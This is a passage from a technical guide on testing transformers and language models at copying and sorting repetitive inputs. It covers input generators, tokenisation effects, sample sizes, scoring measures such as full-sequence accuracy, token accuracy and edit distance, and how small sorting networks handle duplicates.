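The effect of a given switch probability depends on the length of the string. Guo and colleagues use lengths from 30 to 3,000. In their middle condition, about 76% of 30-letter strings consist of one repeated letter, usually because the first block fills the whole string, but sometimes because the next block happens to use the same letter. At 100 letters this falls to 39%, and a 3,000-letter string has about 30 runs. The middle condition is therefore nearly the same as the all-identical one for short strings but very different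 for long ones. A tester who wants to compare lengths could keep the expected number of blocks constant by reducing the switch probability as the string gets longer.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, control repetition through the period, the distance after which a string starts again. They choose a random base string of m letters, each a or b, and repeat it until the result has 1,000 letters. Then they flip each letter to the other one with probability p. Starting from abba and flipping two letters could give

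abba abaa abba aaba

If each symbol in a block of length m is flipped independently with probability p, the block stays intact with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which Wen and colleagues use as their measure of repetition. With m = 10 and p = 0.05, about 60% of the blocks stay intact. The same p damages fewer short blocks, so a tester comparing different periods should adjust it. Keeping 60% of the blocks intact with m = 4 requires p to be about 0.12.

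A random base string can also have a shorter period than intended. Of the 16 base strings of length four over the letters a and b, aaaa and bbbb have period 1, and abab and baba have period 2. A tester who wants strings with period 4 has to discard these four.

Wen and colleagues apply the same idea to the more ordinary task of turning a list of measurements into a Python list. Each list comes from one of nine simulated signals, such as a triangle wave or a train of pulses. The generator creates one cycle of 2 to 10 values, rounds them to two decimal places, and repeats the cycle until the list has 200 to 500 entries.

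Strings with unequal symbol frequencies, which Wen and colleagues call "imbalanced", contain repetition without any planned pattern. In one test, each symbol is independently chosen to be `a` with probability 0.95 and `b` otherwise, as in `aaaaaaaabaaaaaaaaaaa`. Two symbols at different positions match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Two separate stretches of ten symbols are therefore identical with probability 0.905¹⁰, or about 37%, compared with 0.1% when `a` and `b` are equally likely. A model that searches for other copies of the last ten symbols will usually find many matches.

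The same study also uses a recursive generator. It starts with a string s that is a single random symbol. In each round it picks a new random symbol c and replaces s with s + c + s, where the plus signs join strings end to end. Starting from 0 and picking 1, 1 and 0 gives

0 → 010 → 0101010 → 010101000101010

After K rounds the string has 2ᴷ⁺¹ − 1 symbols, and the generator cuts it to the desired length. In the last string above, 0101010 occurs twice. A 0 follows the first copy, and the string ends after the second. Shorter pieces such as 010 occur more often and are also followed by different symbols. Matching a longer piece resolves some of these ambiguities, but further rounds create longer ambiguous pieces, so no fixed number of recent symbols is enough to determine the next one in every string.

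A recursive string of 1,023 symbols depends on only ten random choices, so at most 1,024 such strings exist, and a set of 50 generated at random contains a duplicate about 70% of the time. Wen and colleagues also vary the length at random, which makes exact duplicates much less likely. Testers who fix the length should remove duplicates, because repeating an input adds little information about a model that always gives the same answer to it.

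### What to hold fixed

A comparison is informative only if the two sets of inputs differ in only one respect. Length and alphabet (the set of allowed symbols) are the easiest to change by accident. If a tester compares random strings drawn from 26 letters with periodic strings drawn from two, a difference in accuracy could come from the periodicity or the smaller alphabet.

Each structured condition also needs a matched random condition with the same length, alphabet, instructions and scoring. For a periodic string, one good match is the same string with its letters shuffled, which keeps the letter counts but destroys the period. Shuffling a string of identical letters changes nothing, so its match has to be a random string over the full alphabet. In sorting, shuffling a list changes neither its repeats nor the correct answer, so a better match replaces the repeated values with different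 ones from the same range. If the model also fails on the matched inputs, the failure is not specific to repetition.

Testers who control the training data should keep some families of structure out of it, because a model could otherwise learn a separate trick for each family in the test. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers only on imbalanced strings and also tested them on uniform and recursive ones. Testers can also withhold part of a range, for example by training on multiplicities up to 3 and testing on 4 and above. List lengths in the test should stay within the training range so that length alone cannot cause a failure.

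When testing large language models, the tester also has to decide whether the model may reason at length or run code before answering. A model that reasons at length can number the letters of a string or count the copies of a value, and a model that can run code can sort a list with a single command. A test that allows code execution measures whether the model can write and use a program, so it is weak evidence of whether the network itself can sort. The right setting depends on the claim under test, but the tester has to fix it beforehand and report it. Guo and colleagues treat GPT-5.5 without reasoning and GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning as separate entries.

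The output limit also has to be long enough for the correct answer and any reasoning before it. Guo and colleagues allow 20,000 tokens for strings of at most 3,000 characters. Tests also need a rule for handling technical failures. Wen and colleagues made up to three attempts to get a valid response for each input, but they counted wrong answers as failures and did not retry them.

### Repetition after tokenisation

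A language model receives text as tokens, so repeated characters can form a different pattern in its input. Guo and colleagues give an example from o200k_base, one of OpenAI's tokenisers, which turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token bbbb, and 302 b's into the same 75 tokens followed by one bb. A model copying the first string has to keep track of 75 identical tokens, not 300. In the second string, the final bb could help it stop in the right place.

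Tokenisation can also hide a pattern. Suppose a tokeniser cuts digits into groups of three. The string 011001100110 repeats 0110 and contains only two symbols, but the model receives four different tokens: 011, 001, 100 and 110. If the pattern continues, these tokens recur, so the model is tested on at least four symbols instead of two.

Wen and colleagues choose symbols that each model reads as single tokens. In their recursive strings, the two symbols are 0 and 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus, but 000 and 111 for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They count length in these units, so a string of 1,000 units has 3,000 characters for the last three models. For imbalanced strings, they use the letters a and b separated by spaces, and all five models read each letter as one token.

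The safest check is to run every test input through the model's own tokeniser and measure multiplicity, run length and period on the tokens. For sorting, it also helps to use only numbers with the same token count, because mixing one-token and two-token numbers adds a difficulty unrelated to repetition.

### How many inputs each condition needs

In their main tests of large language models, Guo et al. and Wen et al. both use 50 inputs for each combination of length and condition. If a model gets all 50 right, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 inputs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

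Fifty inputs per condition are enough to detect a large drop in success rate. If a model copies all 50 random strings correctly, it has to fail on at least six of 50 repetitive strings for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two success rates. Detecting a difference of a few percentage points takes hundreds or thousands of inputs per condition.

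The calculation assumes independent draws from a large set of possible inputs, but some structured conditions have very few. At a given length, only 26 strings consist of a single repeated lowercase letter, so 50 random draws contain about 22 different strings on average. The tester can run all 26 instead. To get more evidence about whether the model stops at the right place, the tester can vary the length slightly, say from 290 to 309, which gives 520 different strings.

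The remaining choices usually depend on cost. Testing 50 inputs for each combination of three conditions and five lengths already takes 750 calls per model and reasoning setting, many with long outputs. A small transformer can process thousands of short lists in seconds, so there is little reason to test it on only 50.

### A plan for testing a sorter of ten numbers

Suppose a small transformer has learned to sort lists of ten whole numbers between 1 and 100, with repeats allowed and one token per number. Its training lists were uniformly random, so very few had four or more equal values. The table describes a test.

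| Condition | How to build the lists | Sample list | Number of lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched random | ten different values | 63, 8, 91, 27, 45, 70, 12, 36, 84, 55 | 10,000 |
| Two values | every arrangement that uses both, for ten pairs 1 apart and ten pairs at least 50 apart | 70, 20, 20, 70, 20, 70, 70, 70, 20, 70 | 20,440 |
| One repeated value | 2, 4, 6 or 8 copies of one value, the rest different | 30, 7, 30, 91, 30, 30, 52, 30, 18, 30 | 10,000 for each multiplicity |
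| Even repeats | five values, two copies of each | 52, 7, 91, 30, 7, 18, 30, 52, 18, 91 | 10,000 |
| Gap | ten evenly spaced values, 1, 2, 5 or 10 apart | 44, 41, 50, 47, 42, 48, 45, 43, 49, 46 | 10,000 for each gap |

The lists with six copies of one value and the lists that repeat every value equally often both contain five distinct values. If accuracy differs between them, the number of distinct values cannot explain the difference.

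Besides the two-valued lists, the plan has ten conditions tested by random sampling. With the same correction as for several strata, the upper limit on each condition's failure rate is 5.3/n after n lists with no failures, or about 0.05% for 10,000 lists. The two-valued lists need no such limit because the test covers every arrangement of the 20 chosen pairs, but the result may not hold for other pairs.

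A tester who has trained several networks from different seeds should give each one the same 120,440 lists, so that differences between their scores cannot come from the choice of inputs.

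## Scoring answers by full-sequence accuracy, token accuracy and edit distance

Suppose a model has to sort [3, 1, 7, 3, 2, 1, 3]. The correct output, or target, is [1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 7]. Output A, [1, 2, 3, 7], is what the next-larger-value rule would give. Output B, [1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 7], has a 4 in place of the last 3. Output C, [1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 7], has one 1 too many and one 3 too few.

Testers mostly use three measures for such answers. Two of them are shares, taken over the whole test set:

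full-sequence accuracy = number of outputs identical to their target / number of test inputs

token accuracy = number of target positions that hold the correct token / number of target positions

The third is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the output into the target.

| Output | Identical to the target? | Positions right | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
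| A: [1, 2, 3, 7] | no | 1 of 7 | 3 |
| B: [1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 7] | no | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| C: [1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 7] | no | 5 of 7 | 2 |

Full-sequence accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model's output meets the specification. All three outputs fail by this measure. But a model that scores 0 could be one token away from a correct output on every list or producing nonsense.

A has much lower token accuracy than the others because only its first position is right, even though all its numbers belong in the answer and are in order. Edit distance describes A better, since inserting one 1 and two 3s repairs it. But neither measure identifies the kind of error. The output [1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3] is missing only the last token, yet it has the same scores as B, which contains a number that was never in the input.

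Token accuracy also ignores everything after the last target position. The output [1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7] would have 7 of 7 positions right despite its two extra 7s. Testers can avoid this by counting the end-of-output token as an eighth position, which gives 7 of 8.

### Computing edit distance

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) defines edit distance and the simpler Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. For such sequences, token accuracy is 1 − (Hamming distance / length). Edit distance is never larger than Hamming distance, because one way to correct the output is to substitute every wrong token.

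Finding the cheapest repair takes a table. Let a be the output, with m tokens, and b the target, with n tokens. Let D(i, j) be the edit distance between the first i tokens of a and the first j tokens of b. Turning nothing into j tokens takes j insertions, and turning i tokens into nothing takes i deletions, so D(0, j) = j and D(i, 0) = i. Every other entry is the smallest of three numbers:

- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes aᵢ
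- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts bⱼ
- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if aᵢ and bⱼ differ, which keeps or substitutes aᵢ

A program fills in the table row by row, and the last entry, D(m, n), is the edit distance. For output A, the table looks like this:

| | start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
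| **2** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **7** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The Damerau variant also counts a swap of two neighbouring tokens as one edit. It adds a fourth option, D(i − 2, j − 2) + 1, which applies when aᵢ equals bⱼ₋₁ and aᵢ₋₁ equals bⱼ. With this option, the output [1, 2, 1, 3, 3, 3, 7] has distance 1 instead of 2. This suits sorting, where it is natural to count two neighbours in the wrong order as one mistake. The distances of A, B and C stay the same.

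Longer answers can contain more errors, so testers often divide the edit distance by the length of the longer sequence. This normalised distance lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.43 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.29 for C.

Without normalisation, one very long answer can dominate the mean edit distance. Suppose a model sorts 99 of 100 seven-element lists correctly, but on the last one it writes 3s until it reaches a limit of 20,000 tokens. That answer is at least 19,993 edits from the target, so the mean distance over all 100 lists is about 200. A model that returned an empty list every time would have a mean of only 7. Dividing each distance by the length of the answer or the target, whichever is longer, reduces the long answer's score to almost 1 and the mean to 0.01. Dividing by the target length would leave that answer with a score above 2,800, so it would still dominate the mean. The tester should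 also report how many answers reached the limit.

Mean edit distance depends on both how often a model fails and how badly. *Sparse Sinkhorn Attention* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) was an early evaluation that reported both full-sequence accuracy and edit distance, for several transformers trained to sort sequences of 256 integers. An ordinary transformer got 45.69% of the test sequences entirely right, with a mean edit distance of 0.4252. A version in which each token could attend only to nearby tokens got just 21.12% entirely right, but its mean edit distance was almost the same, at 0.4340.

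Correct answers have distance 0, so the mean distance of the wrong answers is the overall mean distance divided by the share of answers that are wrong. This is 0.78 for the ordinary transformer and 0.55 for the other version. If these distances are normalised, as their size suggests, the ordinary transformer gave fewer wrong answers, but they were further from the correct ones on average.

### Why one lost copy ruins a position-by-position score

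When an output is missing a token, every later token moves one place to the left. If the correct output is [1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 7] and the model leaves out a 1, giving [1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 7], only 3 of 7 positions are right. If it leaves out a 3 instead, giving [1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 7], 5 of 7 are right. The edit distance is 1 in both cases.

If a model leaves out one token, every later position holds the token that belongs in the next one. Such a position is still correct if the two tokens are the same, so token accuracy is more lenient on inputs with many adjacent repeats. Suppose a model copies a string of 1,000 letters but leaves out the first. If all the letters are identical, it still gets 99.9% of the positions right. It gets about 4% right in a random string over 26 letters, and none in a string that alternates between a and b. The mistake is the same each time, and the edit distance is 1 for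 all three strings, but a tester who compared only token accuracies could conclude that the model copies identical letters well and random ones badly.

Edit distance can also be lenient when one symbol is very common. In the imbalanced strings that Wen and colleagues generate, about 95% of the symbols are "a". A model that ignored the input and wrote "a" the right number of times would have a token accuracy of about 95% and a normalised edit distance of about 0.05, but its full-sequence accuracy on long strings would be almost 0. The tester should calculate the score of such a trivial answer before interpreting a partial score.

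### Checking the properties of an answer

A tester can also check whether an output has the properties that the specification requires. For sorting, the output must be in the right order and contain each value as many times as the input does. Only one list passes both checks, so together they are equivalent to comparing the output with the target. Reporting the result of each check separately helps to show what went wrong.

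| Output | In order? | Missing | Added | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1, 3, 3 | nothing | 4 instead of 7 |
| B | yes | 3 | 4 | correct |
| C | yes | 3 | 1 | correct |

All three outputs are sorted, but they differ in the "missing" and "added" columns. A is missing exactly the extra copies of repeated values, B contains a value that isn't in the input, and C has the right values but the wrong number of copies of some of them.

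*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025), a benchmark that asks language models to sort lists, gives each readable answer the average of a sorting score and a faithfulness score. The sorting score is 1 minus the average of the share of all pairs that are out of order and the share of neighbouring pairs that are out of order. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average of the number of missing items and the number of added items, each divided by the input's length. It counts each copy of a repeated item separately, and the share of added items is capped at 1 to limit the effect of answers with many extra items.

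This total overrates short answers. For the example list, the output [1, 7] is missing five of the seven elements, but it has a perfect sorting score and a faithfulness score of 0.64, so its total is 0.82. Reporting the two scores separately is more informative.

Token order matters in copying, so different checks are useful. The tester can record the first wrong position and the length of the output. The model stopped too soon if its output matches the beginning of the target but is shorter, and too late if its output contains the whole target followed by more text. For strings with long runs, it helps to rewrite the target and the output as run lengths, so that aaabbbb becomes a3 b4. If the model outputs aaabbbbb, or a3 b5, the tester can then see that the letters are in the right order but one run is too long.

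### Extracting the answer

A language model may surround its answer with other text, so the tester needs a rule for finding the answer. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) study list reversal, arithmetic and similar tasks. They take the tokens after the word "ANSWER:" as the answer and suggest treating a reply without that word as an empty output.

An empty output has no correct positions, and its edit distance equals the length of the target. Empty outputs have to be included when calculating the scores. If a model gives 36 correct answers, 4 wrong ones and 10 that the tester's program cannot read, its full-sequence accuracy is 72%. Leaving out the unreadable answers would raise this to 90%.

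Herbold gives partial credit to badly formatted answers. An answer that lacks only its closing bracket keeps three quarters of its score, and one that needs special handling keeps half. This makes sense for a benchmark that also measures whether models follow instructions, but for a test of the algorithm, it is clearer to report the share of unreadable answers separately.

The extraction program must also preserve repeated elements. If it stores the elements as a set, which keeps only one copy of each value, output A will look the same as the target. An answer such as [1, 1, 2, ..., 7] is a valid list in Python, which accepts the three dots as an element, so the program has to check for them explicitly, as Herbold's does. A tester who keeps the raw replies can correct such mistakes without running the model again.

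### From token accuracy to full-sequence accuracy

Suppose every token in an answer of L tokens is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then correct with probability

p · p · … · p = pᴸ

If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability p^L. With p = 0.99 and L = 100, this is about 37%. To get 90% of answers entirely right, a model needs a token accuracy of about 99.9% for 100 tokens and 99.99% for 1,000. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves the same relation for answers with k fields, and notes that field accuracy and whole-answer accuracy are equal only when there is one field or when the fields are always right or always wrong.

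If errors are not independent, token accuracy says much less about full-sequence accuracy. Let F be the share of answers with at least one error. The average number of wrong tokens per answer is L(1 − p), and each wrong answer contains between 1 and L of them, so

1 − p ≤ F ≤ L(1 − p)

If token accuracy is 99% and every answer is 100 tokens long, full-sequence accuracy can be anywhere from 0% to 99%. It is 99% if 1% of the answers are completely wrong and the rest are correct, and 0% if every answer contains exactly one wrong token.

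Repeated elements cause this kind of clustering. On random lists of ten values between 1 and 100, the next-larger-value rule has a token accuracy of about 80%, so the formula gives a full-sequence accuracy of 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The actual full-sequence accuracy is 63%, because the rule makes no errors on lists without a repeat, while on the others the first lost copy makes every later position wrong.

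*What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) measured both full-sequence and token accuracy on nine tasks. A Transformer Program is a small transformer whose design restricts each step so that researchers can convert the trained network into readable Python code. Earlier studies of these programs had reported only token accuracy. For each task, Lee and colleagues trained 240 models and selected the best.

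| Task | Required output | Token accuracy | Full-sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | for each element, how often its value occurs | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Sorting | all elements in ascending order | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reversal | all elements in reverse order | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Dyck 1 | for each opening part of a bracket string, whether it is balanced, incomplete or invalid | 99.89% | 98.60% |
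| Dyck 2 | the same, with two kinds of bracket | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Double histogram | for each element, how many distinct values occur as often as its own | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Frequency ranking | the distinct values, most frequent first | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | the digits of the sum | 75.12% | 2.73% |
| Addition with hints | the same, with letters that mark the digits' places | 91.52% | 39.66% |

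The frequency-ranking program predicts five in six tokens correctly but gets the whole sequence right only one time in six. Even the perfect scores were measured only on samples of inputs, and Lee and colleagues later found inputs on which the histogram and sorting programs fail.

The formula can be checked on the bracket strings because they always have 15 brackets. For Dyck 1 it predicts a full-sequence accuracy of 98.4%, close to the measured 98.60%. For Dyck 2 it predicts 90.7%, but the measured value is 95.75%. The wrong answers for Dyck 2 contain 2.3 wrong labels on average, probably because a model that gets one bracket wrong tends to mislabel what follows.

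Token accuracy for frequency ranking also depends on repetition in the input. The target is as long as the input, with filler tokens in the positions the ranking does not need, and the scoring program counts these fillers. If the input is seven 4s, the target is one 4 and six fillers, so a model could get the 4 wrong and still have 6 of 7 positions right.

### A tested law for how errors grow with length

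Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula for independent errors fits language models badly, and they propose another. They assume that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, that the resulting errors add up over the input, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total exceeds a threshold. The same slightly wrong weights operate at every step, so errors at different steps are related. Their law has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, it reduces to

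full-sequence accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r · c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, this gives 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent errors with the same accuracy at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. The law therefore predicts almost perfect answers up to a certain length and then a steep fall.

The law fitted well in nearly every case when tested on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. When the prompt prescribed a method of adding, the law fitted that model too, which suggests that the model had been using different methods for different lengths.

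The good fit does not settle the explanation, because a version of the law with c in place of c² fits about equally well. Raju and Netrapalli prefer c² mainly because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret. The difference matters for repetition. They argue that errors grow with c² when the input contains only a few different tokens, because identical tokens contribute identical errors, which add up instead of partly cancelling. But they varied only input length, so the law does not predict how accuracy changes when a list of fixed length contains more repeats.

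### Teacher forcing and free generation

The scores so far are for free generation, in which the model continues from its own output. Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step and checks only the next one. This is faster because a transformer can process all positions at once.

The two methods can give very different token accuracies. The table shows the next-larger-value rule under teacher forcing on the example list.

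| Correct previous token | none | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Rule's next token | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The rule gets 4 of 7 positions right under teacher forcing, compared with 1 of 7 in free generation. The three errors are exactly where a second or third copy is due. Teacher forcing is good for locating errors because an early mistake does not shift the rest of the answer, but its token accuracy overstates the quality of the answers a user would receive.

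Full-sequence accuracy is the same under teacher forcing and free generation if the model always picks its highest-scoring token and writes only the answer. If the model predicts every token correctly given the correct earlier tokens, it also produces the whole target in free generation. If it predicts any token incorrectly, free generation makes its first error at the first of those tokens.

Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026), in *ROTE*, compare the two methods on periodic strings. They generate a short string, repeat it up to 3,500 symbols, and train a network to predict each symbol from the 100 before it. They hold back the last 100 symbols. After training, the network has to write these from its own output. The probability that it gets them all right is

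(1 − ε₁) · (1 − ε₂) · … · (1 − ε₁₀₀)

where εⱼ is the probability of an error at step j if all the earlier steps were right. This equation needs no independence, and pᴸ is the special case in which all the εⱼ are equal.

Chen and colleagues trained 640 networks of eight designs. Networks with a GRU, a recurrent design similar to the LSTM, reproduced all 100 symbols in 92.5% of runs, compared with 61.3% for ordinary transformers. The 100 symbols available to the networks always determined the next one, so ambiguity cannot explain the failures.

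Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on the most complex strings, using networks with about the same number of parameters. They measured the loss under teacher forcing, which is lower when a network assigns more probability to the correct symbols. RWKV, a design that mixes features of recurrent networks and transformers, had a slightly lower loss than the GRU, 0.039 against 0.047. But it reproduced the 100 symbols in only five of eight runs, while the GRU did so in all eight. Eight runs are too few to rank the designs, but they show that a low loss under teacher forcing does not guarantee a correct answer in free generation.

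### The dispute over all-or-nothing scores

The choice between full-sequence accuracy and partial credit is also central to a dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported abilities that are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the suddenness may come from the scoring. If token errors are independent and token accuracy rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, full-sequence accuracy on 20-token answers rises from 1% to 12% to 82%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 4 to 2 to 0.2.

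Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same outputs from four GPT-3 models of increasing size by full-sequence accuracy and by edit distance. On multiplication and addition, accuracy jumped for the largest models, but edit distance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored measurably above chance. In a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the reported jumps involved exact-match or multiple-choice grading, which give no partial credit. Their calculation assumes independent errors, which they admit is untrue, but the comparison of edit distance with accuracy on real outputs does not depend on that assumption.

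Critics of this argument object that partial credit can measure the wrong thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that 2724 is one edit away from the correct sum, 9724, but is wrong by 7,000. This objection matters less for sorting and copying, where tokens have no place value. Unscrambling the letters of a word is closer to those tasks, and the 2022 paper considered exact match the only sensible measure for it. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance on this task hardly separated easy words from hard ones and was only weakly related to exact match.

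Some jumps remain even under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answers in two multiple-choice tests. Like accuracy, this probability started to rise only once the models' general prediction loss had fallen below a certain level.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on numbers slightly longer than those in training. At many model sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the split, the researchers scored each answer by the loss of its worst token under teacher forcing, a continuous counterpart of full-sequence accuracy in which one bad token makes the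 whole score bad. The two groups remained under this measure. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps.

Full-sequence accuracy has to be the main score for a claim that a model has learned an algorithm, because a partly correct output does not meet the algorithm's specification. For example, a binary search of a nearly sorted list can miss an entry that is there. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that full-sequence accuracy is a poor guide to how quickly a failing model is improving. Token accuracy and edit distance are useful for more specific questions.

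| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often does the model meet the specification? | full-sequence accuracy in free generation |
| At which tokens does it go wrong? | token accuracy under teacher forcing, position by position |
| How much repair does a wrong answer need? | edit distance divided by the longer length |
| Which requirement does a wrong answer break? | separate checks of order, multiplicity, length and stopping |
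| Is a failing model getting closer to a correct procedure? | average loss and the loss of the worst token |

Partial scores are also necessary when full-sequence accuracy is close to 0 in every condition. Suppose a model copies strings of 1,000 letters, with a 1% chance of getting each letter wrong in random strings and 2% in repetitive ones. In a test with 50 strings of each kind, it will almost certainly get none entirely right, so full-sequence accuracy cannot show that repetition doubles the error rate. The mean number of wrong letters does show this, at about 10 for random strings and 20 for repetitive ones. Testing shorter strings would also help, because at 50 letters the expected full-sequence accuracies are 61% and 36%.

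## Sorting lists with repeated or closely spaced values

In a sorted list, equal values have a gap of 0 and consecutive integers have a gap of 1. Small gaps are hard for a network that writes the list one number at a time, because at each step several other numbers lie close to the correct one.

In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer to sort lists of up to eight integers below 256. It sorted eight numbers reasonably well but got fewer than 10% of lists of 100 right. It often confused neighbouring values such as 53 and 54, and most of its wrong numbers were only slightly off. Yan and colleagues therefore built 40% of their test from numbers with small differences and left the other 60% random.

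They also found that once the output passed eight numbers, the attention weights spread out and the model often wrote the same number repeatedly. To prevent this, they added a mask that hides each input element once the model has written it. The masked network sorted lists of 100 numbers without an error. Because the mask hides input positions rather than values, it can in principle hide one 54 and leave another visible.

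### Three small networks that sort digits

Qi and Zhong trained transformers small enough to analyse completely, with a single attention head and about 15,000 weights. Two of their three set-ups are causal, meaning the model writes the answer one number at a time and can attend to the input and its own earlier output. The third is bidirectional and fills in the whole answer at once, so it has no earlier output to attend to.

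| Set-up | Lists | Accuracy on random lists | Accuracy on hard lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, repeats allowed | ten digits from 0 to 9 | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Causal, no repeats | ten different numbers from 0 to 14 | 100% | does not apply |
| Bidirectional, repeats allowed | one to ten digits from 0 to 9 | 100% | 100% |

Qi and Zhong first trained the causal model on uniformly random digits. It did poorly on lists with many copies of one number, especially if the values were also close together, as in 0000011111. Near the middle of the answer, it often wrote a 0 in place of a 1, or the reverse. Qi and Zhong introduced the hard lists because of these errors.

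They replaced the uniform lists with the output of a harder generator, which first picks a set of permitted digits and then draws the whole list from that set. To pick the set, it either chooses a probability p at random between 0 and 1 and includes each digit with probability p, or takes all the digits from one random digit to another. Under the first method, averaging over p gives every set size from 0 to 10 the same probability, 1/11. Roughly one such list in ten therefore uses only two digits, compared with one uniform list in 217,000.

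Even with this training, the causal model failed on 3.2% of the hard lists. Given six 8s and four 9s, it wrote seven 8s and three 9s. Given five 1s and five 9s, it wrote an 8 in place of the first 9. The failures were partly due to the model's size. A larger model, with vectors of length 300 instead of 56, reached about 99.9% accuracy. After Qi and Zhong stopped rewarding this model for improving predictions that were already nearly certain, they found no more counterexamples, though they could not rule out luck.

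The bidirectional model made no errors in the first tests, which used 4,000 lists of each kind. By the rule of three, this puts its failure rate on hard lists below about 0.08%. Qi and Zhong then generated a million more hard lists and found two that it got wrong. The model turned two 8s and eight 9s into one 8 and nine 9s, and a 0 and seven 9s into a list containing a 5. Both inputs contain exactly two distinct values, so Qi and Zhong suggested training on more lists of that kind.

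The model without repeats sorted all 3,003 possible sets of ten numbers chosen from fifteen, which covers every case up to reordering.

### Why the simpler algorithm cannot handle duplicates

The model without repeats follows the next-larger-value rule, which Qi and Zhong established by computing two tables from its weights. The first gives the attention score for every pair of numbers. It shows that the model attends almost entirely to numbers above the last one written, and that the smaller of these generally score higher. The second shows how attending to a number changes the output scores, mainly by raising that number's own score.

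The tables also showed a weakness that the perfect score had hidden. The widest possible gap in these lists is 6, as in 0, 6, 7, …, 14, and only nine of the 3,003 sets contain it. At this gap, the attention pattern breaks the rule by scoring the last number written higher than the correct next one. Qi and Zhong think the model still gets these nine sets right because it saw them all in training.

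The rule never writes a second copy of a number, but using the position in the answer can fix this. At each step, the model would compare the number of input elements greater than the last number written with the number of places still to fill. If there are at least as many greater elements as places, every copy of the last number is already in the answer, and the model should move on to the next larger number. Otherwise, it should write the same number again. For example, suppose the input is [3, 1, 7, 3, 2, 1, 3] and the answer so far is [1, 1, 2, 3]. Only the 7 is greater than 3, but three places remain, so the model should write another 3.

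The bidirectional model uses an algorithm that needs no earlier output. For place j in the answer, it gives every candidate number x the score

score of x = (j − ½) · x + the sum over all input elements a of min(0, a − x)

and picks the x with the highest score. For [3, 1, 3, 2] and the third place, the scores are as follows.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |

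The score peaks at 3, the third smallest element. Raising x by 1 adds j − ½ to the score and subtracts 1 for each element that is at most the old x. The score therefore rises while fewer than j elements are at most x and falls afterwards, so the peak is always at the j-th smallest element. Duplicates need no special treatment because the sum counts every copy.

Attention can compute this score. Attending equally to all the input numbers gives the sum, up to a constant factor, and attending to the start-of-list token gives the term with j. In the weights, Qi and Zhong found that attention was nearly equal across the digits 0 to 8 and that attention to the start token grew steadily with position.

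Repetition can still cause errors, because it multiplies any small error in the weights. Suppose the attention to each 8 is 10% too high, and the input holds six 8s and four 9s. The 8s then count as 6.6 elements instead of 6. At the seventh place, the score for 9 should be higher than the score for 8 by 6.5 − 6 = 0.5, but the difference is now 6.5 − 6.6 = −0.1, so the model writes a seventh 8. With only one 8 in the list, the same error would make it count as 1.1, and the answer would still be correct.

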